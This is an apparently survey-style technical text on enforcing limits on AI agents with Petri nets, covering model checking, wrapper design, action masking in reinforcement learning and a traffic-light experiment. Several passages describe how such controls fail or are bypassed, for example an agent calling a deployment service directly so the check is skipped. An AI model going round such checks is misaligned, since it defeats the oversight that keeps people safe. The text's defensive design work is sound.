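| North–south and west–east are never green together | AG not (Green *sn* = 1 and Green *we* = 1) | true |
| West–east can always become green again | AG EF (Green *we* = 1) | true |
| In every endless run, west–east becomes green again and again | G F (Green *we* = 1) | false |

A model checker can evaluate the second formula from the inside out. It first labels the one marking in which *we* is green, then follows the arrows of the reachability graph backwards and labels every marking that leads to a labelled one. This adds M₀, and then the three markings with another group on green. All five markings now have the label, so the formula is true.

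For the third formula, a checker usually looks for a counterexample. It builds a small automaton that accepts exactly the endless runs that break the requirement, combines it with the reachability graph, and searches for a loop that the automaton accepts. For the junction's net, it soon finds a loop in which RtoG(*sn*) and GtoR(*sn*) alternate forever. A stricter net that makes the groups take turns would rule out this loop.

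### What the proofs cost in the worst case

These methods work well on small nets, but in the worst case the computation grows very quickly. The costs depend on the question and the kind of net:

| Question | Kind of net | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | at most one token per place | PSPACE-complete |
| Coverability | any plain net | complete for exponential space |
| Boundedness | any plain net | complete for exponential space |
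| Reachability | any plain net | Ackermann-complete |
| Reachability | two or more unbounded places that the net can test for emptiness | undecidable |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. A one-safe net with n places can have up to 2ⁿ markings, but a program can search for a path between two of them without storing them all. The search may still take exponential time.

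*Compiling Petri Net Mutual Reachability in Presburger* (2022) notes that deciding coverability can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. The same is true of deciding whether two markings are reachable from each other, which bears on whether an agent can undo what it has done.

Reachability is far harder. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that an algorithm for it exists, but the problem's exact complexity remained open until 2021. Czerwiński and Orlikowski (2021), in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete*, and independently Leroux (2021), in *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive*, proved a lower bound that matches the Ackermannian upper bound known since 2019. The first three values of the Ackermann function, as Czerwiński and Orlikowski define it, are 2, 4 and 16. The fourth is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of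 2 and so on, with 65,536 twos.

Leroux's comparison of three kinds of counter programs helps explain the difference between coverability and reachability. If a program can only add to and subtract from its counters, deciding whether it can finish is equivalent to coverability. If it can also test counters for zero, but only at the end, the problem is equivalent to reachability. If it can test for zero at any time, the problem is undecidable, even with two counters.

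The tests at the end are so powerful because they can replace earlier ones. A plain net cannot stop a run that wrongly treats a place as empty. But in both proofs, the net is built so that every such mistake leaves tokens in another place. If that place is empty at the end, the run made no mistakes.

These results are less discouraging for a net that limits an agent, because its designer seldom has to solve the reachability problem for an unbounded net. Whether the net can reach a forbidden situation is usually a coverability question, which can often be answered by simple arithmetic with an invariant. Many process models are also one-safe, since most of their places stand for conditions that are either true or false.

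### Colours, time and inhibitor arcs

In a coloured net, each token carries a value, and a transition can have a condition on the values of the tokens it takes. The junction then needs only three places, Red, Green and Safe, and two transitions. The tokens in Red and Green carry the name of their group. If the tokens also carry the number of their junction, the same three places are enough for ten junctions.

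If a coloured net has finitely many values, a program can unfold it into an equivalent plain net, so every method described above still applies. (This unfolding removes the values, unlike the loop-free unfoldings in the previous section.) Gu and Zhu's construction gives the plain net a place for each pair of a coloured place and a value, and a transition for each permitted combination of values. The ten junctions become 90 places and 80 transitions again. But a single coloured transition with three variables of 100 values each can turn into a million plain ones. Of the 252 coloured nets in the 2023 contest, only 218 came with a plain version, because some of the others would have become too large. If the values are numbers with no upper limit and a condition can compare them with zero, two tokens can act as Leroux's two counters, and reachability becomes undecidable.

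Timed nets can express rules such as "a green phase lasts at least ten seconds". In a common version, each transition has an earliest and a latest delay, counted from when it becomes enabled, and it must fire by the latest time unless another firing disables it first. These delays let a net test whether a place is empty. Suppose two transitions compete for the same token. One also needs a token from place p and must fire at once, while the other has to wait a second. The slower one can fire only if p is empty. Reachability is therefore undecidable for such nets in general. If the net is bounded, programs can group the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many classes and check those.

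Inhibitor arcs provide the same test directly, so two unbounded places with such arcs are enough to make reachability undecidable. Leroux mentions one exception. Reachability stays decidable if the designer ranks the places and a test of one place also requires all the lower-ranked ones to be empty. A bounded place can be tested without an inhibitor arc by using the complementary place described in the previous section.

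Some proofs about the plain net still hold when delays and inhibitor arcs are added, because these only prevent firings that the plain net would allow. A marking that is unreachable in the plain net therefore stays unreachable. The junction's invariants hold with any minimum or maximum green time, and two groups are still never green together.

Adding a rule to a net may invalidate proofs of liveness or freedom from deadlock, because they rely on firings that the new rule might forbid. For example, a designer might add an inhibitor arc so that the north–south traffic light can turn red only when no pedestrian is waiting. If pedestrians can cross only when that light is red, the first one to arrive keeps it green forever. The coverability tree also doesn't work for nets with inhibitor arcs, because it depends on extra tokens never disabling a transition.

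### Current tools and the sizes they handle

The Model Checking Contest is the best public record of what verification programs can do with Petri nets. In 2023, each run had at most one hour (half an hour for each question about a global property, such as liveness), four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Amat and colleagues report what share of the questions at least one program answered:

| Question | Share answered in 2023 |
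|---|---|
| Is the net one-safe? | 100% |
| Reachability formulas | 98.1% |
| Can the net deadlock? | 97.6% |
| LTL formulas | 96.8% |
| Is the net live? | 95.5% |
| Largest number of tokens in given places | 94.9% |
| CTL formulas | 86.5% |
| Size of the full state space | 73.2% |

The reachability formulas include safety rules like the one for the junction, and the programs do much better on them than at computing the size of the state space. They can often answer without visiting every marking. SMPT, from Toulouse, combines the state equation with invariants and traps. ITS-Tools, from Sorbonne University, first replaces the net with a smaller one that gives the same answer. This kind of preparation can matter more than the search. With it, an older program, Marcie, answered 7,767 questions about global properties, up from 624.

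These percentages may be slightly optimistic for someone who needs a safety proof. The organisers generate the formulas at random, and a single example each was enough to settle about three quarters of the reachability formulas about enabled transitions and about half of those about token counts. Proving that something never happens is typically harder than finding a case where it does.

According to *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026), the contest had 147 models in 1,953 versions. One new model, of a supply chain, had up to 130,004 places and 80,003 transitions. Another had only 348 places but 79,094 transitions and almost 2.5 million arcs. The organisers set these nets, but the programs did not answer every question about them. One of the organisers' slides gives the share of all requested values that the programs computed together as 79%,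 while another mentions about 90–95%, without explaining the difference.

Six programs took part in 2026. TAPAAL, from Aalborg University, gave the most correct answers for reachability, CTL and LTL formulas, and ITS-Tools gave the most for global properties and token limits. The program tedd, part of the TINA toolset from Toulouse, led in computing state spaces. Both TINA and TAPAAL can also analyse nets with time.

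The number of places in a net is a poor guide to how hard it will be to analyze. In the 2023 contest, no program could compute any of the requested figures about the state space for six of the models, although other models with far more places were easier. A designer therefore has to try a tool on the actual net. A process model for an agent will usually be much smaller than the largest models in the contest.

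The tools can also make mistakes, though the established ones rarely do. In 2026, all 182,819 of the TAPAAL answers that the organisers could assess were correct, while ITS-Tools had three wrong out of 183,862 and petrivet, a newcomer, had 46 wrong out of 1,867. The organisers have no independent list of right answers, so they mostly judge an answer by whether other tools agree with it. For a limit that has to keep people safe, it makes sense to run two unrelated tools, or to use SMPT's option of producing a certificate for an invariant, which someone can check separately.

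## Connecting the net to the agent and its environment

The proof that two crossing groups are never green together is about tokens in the net. For it to apply to the traffic lights, a program has to link each place to a condition at the real junction and each transition to an action. Sachweh and colleagues call this program a wrapper because it surrounds the environment. The agent's actions and the environment's observations all pass through it. They built it on Gymnasium, a Python library that gives simulated environments a standard interface.

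### The wrapper and its two mappings

The wrapper has five inputs:

CW(E, (P, T, F), φ_P, φ_T, r̃).

E is the environment, and P, T and F are the net's places, transitions and arcs. The function φ_P maps each place to a state of the environment, and φ_T maps each transition to an action. The last input, r̃, is a function that calculates the reward from the old state, the new state and the chosen action.

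"State" in the definition of φ_P is best read as "condition". The place Red *sn* stands for the condition that the north–south light is red. It holds a token in four of the junction's five markings, so it cannot stand for one complete state of the junction. Safe stands for the condition that all the lights are red, which no single lamp shows.

The mask comes from φ_T. At the marking M, the allowed actions are

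A(M) = {φ_T(t) : t is enabled at M}.

Sachweh and colleagues define a state-enhanced Markov decision process for the agent. Its states are pairs (s, x), where s comes from the net and x is the outside observation. The reward and the probability of the next pair (s′, x′) both depend on the current pair and the action. At the junction, s consists of nine token counts and x of the 16 traffic numbers. As long as only the agent changes the lights, the firing rule determines s′ from s and the action. All the randomness is then in x′, because car arrivals are unpredictable.

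### One step of the loop

A complete step has seven parts:

1. The wrapper reads the outside observation and the marking.
2. It checks each transition against Pre and lists the enabled ones.
3. It uses φ_T to turn this list into a list of allowed actions.
4. The agent chooses an action.
5. The environment carries out the action.
6. The wrapper fires the corresponding transition, which updates the marking.
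7. It uses φ_P to compare the new marking with the environment, place by place.

Sachweh and colleagues include φ_P to keep the net consistent with the environment, but they do not describe what the wrapper does if the two disagree. This question would come up at a real junction, but it may never have come up in their simulation, where only the agent changes the lights and every command works.

The agent can also choose from all the actions, with the wrapper checking the choice afterwards. If the net forbids the chosen action, the wrapper of Sachweh and colleagues carries out a neutral one instead. Gu and Zhu's program has to check afterwards because a language model can propose anything it can express in text. The program maps each proposal to a transition and checks the proposal's arguments. It then tests whether the transition is enabled and whether the supervisor permits it. If any of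 these checks fails, the model receives an error message and may try again.

Gu and Zhu also require the program to handle actions and events one at a time. Two agents sharing the junction might request different green lights at the same time. If the program checks both requests before firing either transition, the token is still in Safe for each check, so both requests pass.

### Three steps at the junction

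In this example, the agent chooses from all nine actions and the wrapper checks its choice afterwards. All the lights are red at the start, and most of the waiting cars are in the north–south lanes.

| Step | Marking before | Agent's choice | Enabled? | Effect on the lights | Marking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M₀, all red | RtoG(*sn*) | yes | north–south turns green | M₁ |
| 2 | M₁, *sn* green | RtoG(*we*) | no | none | M₁ |
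| 3 | M₁, *sn* green | GtoR(*sn*) | yes | north–south turns red | M₀ |

After step 1, the wrapper finds that Green *sn* holds a token and the north–south light is green. The other eight places also match the lights.

By step 2, a queue has formed in the west–east lanes, and the agent chooses a green light for them. Safe is empty, so the wrapper fires no transition and leaves the lights unchanged. Time still passes, and north–south cars keep crossing. In step 3, the agent ends the north–south green phase, which returns the token to Safe, so the wrapper would allow RtoG(*we*) in a fourth step.

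With a mask, the agent could not have made the choice in step 2, because RtoG(*we*) would not have been on its list.

### Why the agent needs to see the marking

The same 16 traffic numbers can occur in M₀ and in M₁. RtoG(*we*) is allowed in M₀ but forbidden in M₁, so an agent that receives only the traffic numbers cannot tell when it may choose this action.

A mask stops such an agent from breaking the rule, but the agent can still misjudge the value of an allowed action. Leaving the lights unchanged is allowed in both markings, but it keeps everyone waiting in M₀ and lets the north–south cars through in M₁. Without seeing the marking, the agent has to use the same value estimate for both cases, so the estimate will be wrong for at least one.

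It is unclear whether the agents at the junction received the marking. Sachweh and colleagues include it in their definition, but they describe the observations in their experiment as 16 values, all about traffic. If the agents received nothing else, they could not see which light was green, which would help explain why those without a mask still made so many forbidden choices after training.

To include the marking, the agent needs only four extra numbers, because the invariants determine the other five counts from the four Green ones. Nets with time require more information. *Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics* (Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues, 2026) also gives the agent each token's colour and remaining processing time, because a machine that will finish in a second differs from one that has just started.

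Sometimes a designer has good reason to hide part of the net from the agent. *GymPN* (Lo Bianco, Dijkman and van Jaarsveld, 2025) presents a software library that can leave single places or token attributes out of the observation. For example, an agent that assigns tasks to employees should not see which tasks will arrive tomorrow, because a real planner would not know either. But hiding an input place of one of the agent's own actions brings back the problem at the junction.

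None of this affects safety, because the wrapper does the checking. Gu and Zhu's language model need not see the marking at all.

### When actions and transitions do not match

At the junction, no transition maps to leaving the lights unchanged, so the formula for A(M) would never include that action, and the designer has to add it by hand. Gu and Zhu's program refuses every action without a transition, which is a sensible default. The designer can then exempt actions that change none of the conditions the places represent.

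An exempt action is dangerous if it changes something the marking is meant to track. Suppose a software update adds a "flash yellow" command and somebody puts it on the exempt list. When the agent uses the command, the lights change but the marking doesn't, and the comparison in part 7 of the loop detects the mismatch only afterwards. The designer should therefore review the exempt list after every update.

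The choice of neutral action also depends on the environment. Leaving traffic lights unchanged for another moment is harmless, but a vehicle heading for a wall needs to brake, so sending it no new command would be a poor replacement for a forbidden one.

One action can also have several transitions. The rule about testing a program before deployment needed two transitions labelled "edit", one for a tested program and one for an untested program. If both could be enabled at once, the wrapper would have no basis for choosing which to fire, and the wrong choice could allow a deployment that the rule forbids. The designer can use an invariant to prove that the two are never enabled together. If both transitions are legitimate options, the agent should choose between them. In *Action-Evolution Petri Nets* (Lo Bianco, Dijkman and colleagues, 2023), each action specifies a transition and the exact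 tokens it takes, such as one task and one employee.

An action may also stand for a sequence of transitions, as the composite events do in *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At the junction, "switch to west–east" could mean GtoR(*sn*) followed by RtoG(*we*). In M₁ the second transition is not enabled until the first has fired, so the wrapper has to try the sequence on a copy of the marking. It also needs a rule for what to do if the environment stops halfway through the sequence.

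Sachweh and colleagues similarly describe their green actions as automatically turning all the other lights red. This has no effect in their net, because RtoG is enabled only when the other lights are already red.

φ_T cannot represent the opposite case, several actions for one transition, because it gives each transition a single action. Gu and Zhu instead map each proposal to a transition, so different proposals can use the same one. They consider this mapping the part most prone to error in practice. In one of their examples, a program maps a call that deletes the production database to the transition for deleting a test copy. The net works as designed, but the company loses its data. Analysing the net cannot reveal such a mistake, so someone has to run each action in a test system and see what it does.

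### Events the agent did not cause

Orders arrive, machines break down and people press buttons without asking the agent. These events need transitions too, but no entry in the list of actions. Lo Bianco and colleagues label every transition in *Action-Evolution Petri Nets* as either an action or an "evolution", meaning an event in the environment. Their program works as follows:

1. It fires evolution transitions until none can fire at the present time.
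2. If an action transition can fire, it gives the agent a new observation, together with the rewards since the last action. It adds these up and divides them by one plus the time elapsed.
3. It translates the agent's choice into a transition and its tokens, and fires it.
4. When no more actions are possible at that time, it returns to the events, moving the clock forward if necessary.

They tested this on three small problems and needed no extra code to connect each net to the learning algorithm. In one, a worker on a grid had to pick up orders before they disappeared. The trained agent collected 96.8 of a possible 98 on average, whereas a random policy collected 6.0. The other two problems were too easy to be informative, since a random policy already scored about 187 out of 200.

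In these experiments, the net is the simulated environment, so the two cannot differ. The same is true of the factory models of Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) models even random job arrivals and machine failures inside the net. On a real shop floor, a machine can break down without a transition firing, so the net's state may no longer match the factory's.

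A correct proof about the net may not hold for the environment if the wrapper misses an event. Suppose the north–south light is green and an approaching ambulance triggers a priority system, which turns that light red and the west–east light green. The wrapper has no information about the priority system, so the net still shows the north–south light as green.

- The marking is still M₁, with a token in Green *sn*.
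- The agent chooses GtoR(*sn*). The light is already red, so nothing changes on the road, but the firing returns the token to Safe.
- The net is now in M₀, and the agent chooses RtoG(*swne*). The wrapper allows it.

Two crossing groups are now green, although every invariant still holds in the net. To prevent this, the designer can add a transition for the priority system that moves one token from Green *sn* to Red *sn* and another from Red *we* to Green *we*. Safe correctly stays empty. Similar transitions must cover cases where another group, or none, is green when the ambulance arrives.

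The wrapper must also detect that the event has happened. Gu and Zhu's program fires an event's transition only after observing the event. If an observed event matches no enabled transition, the program stops admitting actions and calls a human, because the marking may be wrong. This check misses events that nobody reports, and it can miss a late report if the matching transition is still enabled when the report arrives. Gu and Zhu suggest checking the source directly before a risky action, for example to find out whether an incident has frozen software releases. A supervisor plans ahead for events that may still happen.

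### Delayed and failed actions

The junction's net changes a light in a single step, but real lights have a yellow phase. If the wrapper fires GtoR(*sn*) as soon as it sends the command, the token returns to Safe while cars are still crossing, and another group could get green.

The solution is to split GtoR into two transitions and add a Yellow place for each group. The agent's action moves the token from Green to Yellow. When the signal hardware confirms that the light is red, the second transition removes the token from Yellow and puts one token in Red and one in Safe. Safe and all the Green and Yellow places together always hold exactly one token, so the proof still works.

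In a simulation, a fixed delay can replace the confirmation. Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues do this for factory vehicles, whose unloading transition cannot fire until the transport time has passed. A real vehicle can be late, so an arrival signal is safer than a timer.

Some failed commands are more dangerous than others. If RtoG(*we*) fires but the light stays red, the net still treats the west–east group as green and blocks the others. This annoys drivers but endangers nobody. If GtoR(*sn*) fires and the light stays green, the token is back in Safe, so the net can let another group turn green and cars can collide. A wrapper should therefore remove permissions before it sends a command and restore them only after confirming that the command worked. If the wrapper fails in between, some safe actions may be blocked, but no unsafe ones will be permitted.

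An action may have succeeded even if no reply arrives. If an agent deploys a program and the confirmation gets lost, returning the approval token would allow a second deployment with the same approval. The wrapper has to hold the token until someone has checked whether the deployment succeeded.

### When the marking no longer matches the world

The marking can be wrong from the start. If the wrapper restarts while the north–south light is green and loads M₀, it will allow another light to turn green at the same time. Gu and Zhu give the example of an initial marking that contains an approval no human gave. The wrapper should read the lights before it sets the initial marking, and take approvals from a record the agent cannot edit.

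While the system runs, the comparison in part 7 is the main protection. It must use independent readings, such as the electric current in each lamp. Adding up the net's tokens is useless here, because firing preserves the invariants even when the marking is wrong. The comparison should also wait for slow lamps, or it will raise false alarms.

If the readings and the marking disagree, the wrapper should stop accepting actions and bring the environment to a known state. At the junction, it can turn all the lights red, confirm that they are red, and restart from M₀. Copying the readings into the marking is riskier, because two green lights match no reachable marking and a faulty sensor could add a token to Safe. Some places have no sensor, such as one that records whether a program has been tested since its last edit. For that place, the wrapper has to rely on a log, or require a new test if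 the log is incomplete.

### Can the agent be swapped freely?

Sachweh and colleagues conclude that, with a verified net, the agent "can be replaced flexibly" by another agent or control policy. This is largely right for the traffic rule. The check uses only the marking and the chosen action, so how the agent made its choice does not matter. The wrapper carried out none of the unmasked agents' forbidden choices. Gu and Zhu prove more generally that safety holds for every sequence of proposals if the supervisor is safe, the net tracks the real system, and no action or event bypasses the program. Mallozzi and colleagues also describe their monitors as independent of the learning algorithm, but used them only during training.

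Even with a verified net, a new agent can break the connection if it has actions that φ_T does not cover or access that the old agent lacked. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, an agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line, so the call bypasses the program. They recommend isolating the agent and giving the necessary credentials only to a trusted program.

A new agent may also expose an old mistake. If the previous agent never chose RtoG(*swne*), nobody would have noticed that this action's command was wired to the wrong lights. An engineer should therefore test every action in every marking before the swap. The junction has 5 × 9 = 45 combinations, of which the wrapper should allow 13 and refuse 32. Larger nets will have too many combinations to test them all, but an engineer can still test each action at least once where it is allowed and once where it is forbidden.

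Traffic flow depends heavily on the agent. Sachweh and colleagues measured an average waiting time of 6.6 with their best masked agent and 24.5 with one of two fixed light cycles, although both obeyed the net. The wrapper also has to stay in place after training because, as Lassoued, Lier and Schwung point out, an agent trained with a mask on its network's output does not learn the mask's rules.

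## How an agent learns when some actions are forbidden

Suppose the north–south light is green and the agent might turn the west–east light green too. With a penalty, the designer lets this happen but lowers the agent's reward. With replacement, the wrapper carries out an allowed action instead of the one the agent chose. With masking, a mask removes the forbidden action from the agent's list before it chooses. Replacement and masking both protect the drivers, but the agent learns something different in each case.

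### Penalty, replacement and masking

| Treatment | What the learner records | Can the environment carry out a violation? | Must the restriction stay on after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | the forbidden action, with a lower reward | yes | there is none, and the trained agent may still break the rule |
| Replacement, with a penalty | a penalty for the proposal, and the real reward for the replacement | no | yes |
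| Replacement, without a penalty | the replacement's reward, for the proposal too | no | yes |
| Masking | only allowed actions | no | yes |

Even a large penalty may not stop an agent from taking a forbidden action. In the grid worlds of Mallozzi and colleagues, stepping into water cost the agent 10 points, as much as it earned by reaching the goal. In one plotted run, an agent without monitors kept stepping into water long after its training had converged.

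Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, raise a more basic objection to penalizing forbidden actions. In the tasks they study, whether an action is forbidden in a given state is fixed, and the agent can find out in one attempt. Rewards are often noisy, so the agent has to average many of them. A penalty combines the prohibition and the reward in one signal, so the agent treats a certain prohibition as another noisy estimate.

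When a forbidden action is replaced with an allowed one, the learner must record a result for the action it proposed, even though the environment never carried it out. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the two options in the table. If the learner records a penalty, it may learn to avoid proposing the forbidden action, but this is not guaranteed. If it records the reward that the replacement earned, it has no reason to avoid proposing the forbidden action, because doing so has the same result as proposing the replacement.

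A penalty can also make the result worse. In a 15 by 9 grid world, Alshiekh and colleagues let some agents submit a ranking of three actions. The shield carried out the first safe action, and the learner could update its estimates for the rejected actions in the same step. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path. This is a single small task, so it doesn't establish that penalties hurt learning in general.

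Mallozzi and colleagues combined replacement with a penalty of 0.1 for each attempted violation. In their smallest grids, 96% of the training runs with monitors converged in the time allowed, compared with 78% of those without. In the largest grids, the figures were 66% and 2%. Part of this gain came from help with the task, because two of the five monitors made the agent switch on lights and open doors, which it had to do anyway to reach the goal.

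*I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) adds a term to the training loss so that the agent learns from rejected actions. Agents trained this way had fewer actions rejected during training than ordinary agents.

The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also lists projection, which changes an unsafe action to the closest safe one. Projection makes sense for a steering angle, but it has little use in a Petri net, where the actions are separate steps with no obvious distance between them.

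### The masked Q-learning update

Sachweh and colleagues use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. When it has received the reward r and reached the next state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)].

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. In ordinary Q-learning, the maximum runs over all actions a′. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) restricts the maximum to the actions allowed in s′. Sachweh and colleagues adopt this masked update and take the allowed actions from the net, so a′ must belong to A(M′), where M′ is the new marking.

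For example, suppose all the lights are red and the agent turns the north–south light green. Its present estimate for this action is −40, and the reward is −5 because cars are waiting. Let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. In the next marking, M₁, the agent has these estimates:

| Action in M₁ | Allowed? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the lights unchanged | yes | −30 |
| GtoR(*sn*) | yes | −36 |
| RtoG(*we*) | no | 0 |

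All the estimates started at 0. A mask has kept the agent from ever trying RtoG(*we*) in M₁, so that estimate is still 0, as are those of the six other forbidden actions. The two versions of the update give:

- Masked: 0.9 × (−40) + 0.1 × (−5 + 0.9 × (−30)) = −36 − 3.2 = −39.2
- Unmasked: 0.9 × (−40) + 0.1 × (−5 + 0.9 × 0) = −36 − 0.5 = −36.5

This small difference grows as the update is repeated. If the estimates for M₁ stayed the same, the masked estimate would approach −32 and the unmasked one −5. The unmasked update is based on a next step that the net will never allow. In a neural network, the estimates for untried actions don't stay at exactly 0, because the parameters affect many states at once, but those estimates are still guesses.

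An agent that applies the mask only when choosing actions is therefore safe but may learn a poor policy. Kalweit and colleagues show this with a small tree of decisions. One branch offers a return of 3 through an unsafe state or 1 by a safe path. The other branch is safe and has a return of 2.

- An agent with no mask takes the unsafe path and gets 3.
- An agent that learns without a mask and gets one only afterwards heads for the 3, finds the unsafe step blocked, and ends up with 1.
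- An agent that learns with the masked update expects only 1 from the first branch, so it takes the other and gets 2.

Kalweit and colleagues added more unsafe branches with tempting returns. They compared the masked update with ordinary Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The masked update needed 25% fewer samples with one such branch and up to 90% fewer with ten.

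Applying the mask to every choice, including the random ones during exploration, makes the agent safe. The masked update only corrects the estimates, so it is not enough by itself.

### Masking in policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's policy directly, without having to compare value estimates for every action. A neural network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits l₁, l₂, … into probabilities:

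pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + …).

To mask an action, the program replaces the action's logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes its probability almost zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, each with a logit of 1. The agent chooses a₀ and receives a return of 1. The gradient measures how strongly this pushes each logit up or down.

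| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability, a₂ masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient, no mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient, a₂ masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the policy gradient theorem still applies when actions are masked, even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the theorem requires. The masked gradient is therefore the correct gradient for the masked policy.

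The program has to use the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to learn. Huang and Ontañón also tested a careless version that chose actions with the mask but calculated the gradient without it. Its policy changed far more abruptly between updates. On their largest map, the agents needed 49% of the training time to reach the target return, compared with 18% when the gradient also used the mask.

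Huang and Ontañón's main experiment compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simple strategy game in which the agent had to gather resources. With masks, the agents reached an average return of 40 on all four map sizes. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. On the smallest map, the penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask, while agents with a penalty of 1 avoided forbidden actions but gathered nothing. On the three larger maps, none of the penalties led to an average return above 1.

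The gap is so large because valid actions are rare in this game. On the largest map, a random choice selects a usable unit only 0.35% of the time. Even the most restrictive markings at the junction allow two of the nine actions, so a mask should make much less difference there.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains another difficulty of learning without a mask. Suppose an agent must walk along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". This action is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. Because the network uses the same parameters in both places, the probability also falls at the staircase before the agent has ever reached it.

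For policies whose logits are linear in a set of features, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the sum of the reductions from all training steps so far. The proof assumes that "descend" is always worse than some valid action in the corridor and that the features of the two places overlap. With nine actions and K = 3, the probability falls from 11% to at most 0.6% by the time the agent arrives. A mask prevents this because training in the corridor no longer lowers the logit for "descend".

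Many process models contain an action that is rarely allowed, such as a deployment that first requires a test and an approval. A mask is probably most useful for these actions.

The disadvantage is that the agent comes to depend on the mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed it after training, the average return fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest. On the three larger maps, the agents selected an invalid unit between 129 and 165 times per episode of at most 200 steps. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung show that training lowers the logits of allowed actions that turn out badly, but not those of masked actions. Without the mask, the agent may therefore be more likely to choose a forbidden action than a mediocre allowed one.

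Zabounidis and colleagues address this by also training the network to predict which actions are valid. When they used the predictions instead of the true mask, performance fell only from 43.9 to 43.2. The predictions are useful if no true mask is available after training. With a Petri net, however, the program only has to compare the marking with Pre to get the true mask, so there is little reason to use a prediction that might be wrong.

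Reboul and colleagues consider tasks in which computing the mask is slow, such as designing a building, where checking each change may require a long simulation. Their agent learns the mask from its own attempts. If a linear formula with d features determines which actions are valid, and each attempt reveals the formula's exact value, the agent makes at most d mistakes, while an agent with a correct net makes none.

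### Convergence on the combined process

Proofs that a learning algorithm converges usually assume a Markov decision process. A mask that depends on past events seems to violate this assumption. Alshiekh and colleagues solve the problem for shields by treating the environment and the shield as one larger process.

The same argument works for a net. As in the state-enhanced process described earlier, each state is a pair (x, M), but x must now be the full state of the environment. The agent can take only the actions in A(M), and the probability of each next pair depends only on the current pair and the action. The combined process is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges to the best policy on such processes will also converge to the best policy that the net allows.

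If other events move tokens, their probabilities must also depend only on the current pair and the action. The agent must observe the marking or be able to work it out from x. Every pair that can occur must leave the agent at least one allowed action, so a deadlock in the net must end the episode.

When the wrapper replaces a forbidden action, it must choose the substitute by a rule that stays fixed throughout training. The rule may depend on the state and may involve chance. If an engineer changed the neutral action halfway through, the same proposal would have a different effect, and the agent's earlier experience would come from a process that no longer existed.

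The argument preserves a convergence guarantee only if the learning algorithm already has one. Q-learning with a table of estimates converges if the agent keeps trying every allowed action in every state and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table, has no such general guarantee, with or without a Petri net. The convergence theorem of Kalweit and colleagues doesn't provide one, because it covers constrained policy iteration, which calculates with known transition probabilities.

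The best policy that the net allows may earn less reward than the best policy without the net. This loss is acceptable when the net forbids collisions. But if the net is stricter than necessary, the agent loses reward that more training cannot recover.

### The junction experiment

Sachweh and colleagues tested masking with deep Q-networks that had two hidden layers of 64 units each. The masked agents used the Petri net for exploration, for choosing actions and for the update. The unmasked agents chose from all nine actions, and the wrapper replaced any forbidden choice with a neutral action.

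Each training run lasted 15 million steps. The reward was a weighted sum of several measurements, and the researchers trained each kind of agent with 256 combinations of weights. They picked the two best agents of each kind and tested each in 200 simulations of at most 1,000 steps. They tested two fixed light cycles in the same way.

| Controller | Forbidden proposals | Average waiting time | Average length of a simulation |
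|---|---|---|---|
| Masked agent, best | 0% | 6.56 | 1,000 steps |
| Masked agent, second best | 0% | 6.89 | 1,000 steps |
| Unmasked agent, best | 35.5% | 7.24 | 1,000 steps |
| Unmasked agent, second best | 39.1% | 7.56 | 995 steps |
| Fixed cycle, shorter green phases | 0% | 17.22 | 133 steps |
| Fixed cycle, longer green phases | 0% | 24.51 | 395 steps |

Both masked agents did better than both unmasked ones, and the average wait was about 9% shorter with the best masked agent than with the best unmasked one. All four did far better than the fixed cycles. The fixed-cycle simulations ended so early that their waiting times are hard to compare with the others, but ending early was also a poor result.

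The masked agents' rate was 0% because the method prevented them from choosing forbidden actions. The unmasked agents' rates count the forbidden actions they proposed, none of which reached the lights.

The unmasked agents also had no incentive to follow the rule. The reward formula could include a bonus of at least 200 points for each allowed action, but the bonus had zero weight for both selected agents. If the neutral action leaves the lights unchanged, then when one group has green, the seven forbidden actions have the same effect as the ninth action, which extends the green phase. An agent that prefers to wait can choose any of the eight. The high rates therefore don't show that these agents would have been unable to learn the rule.

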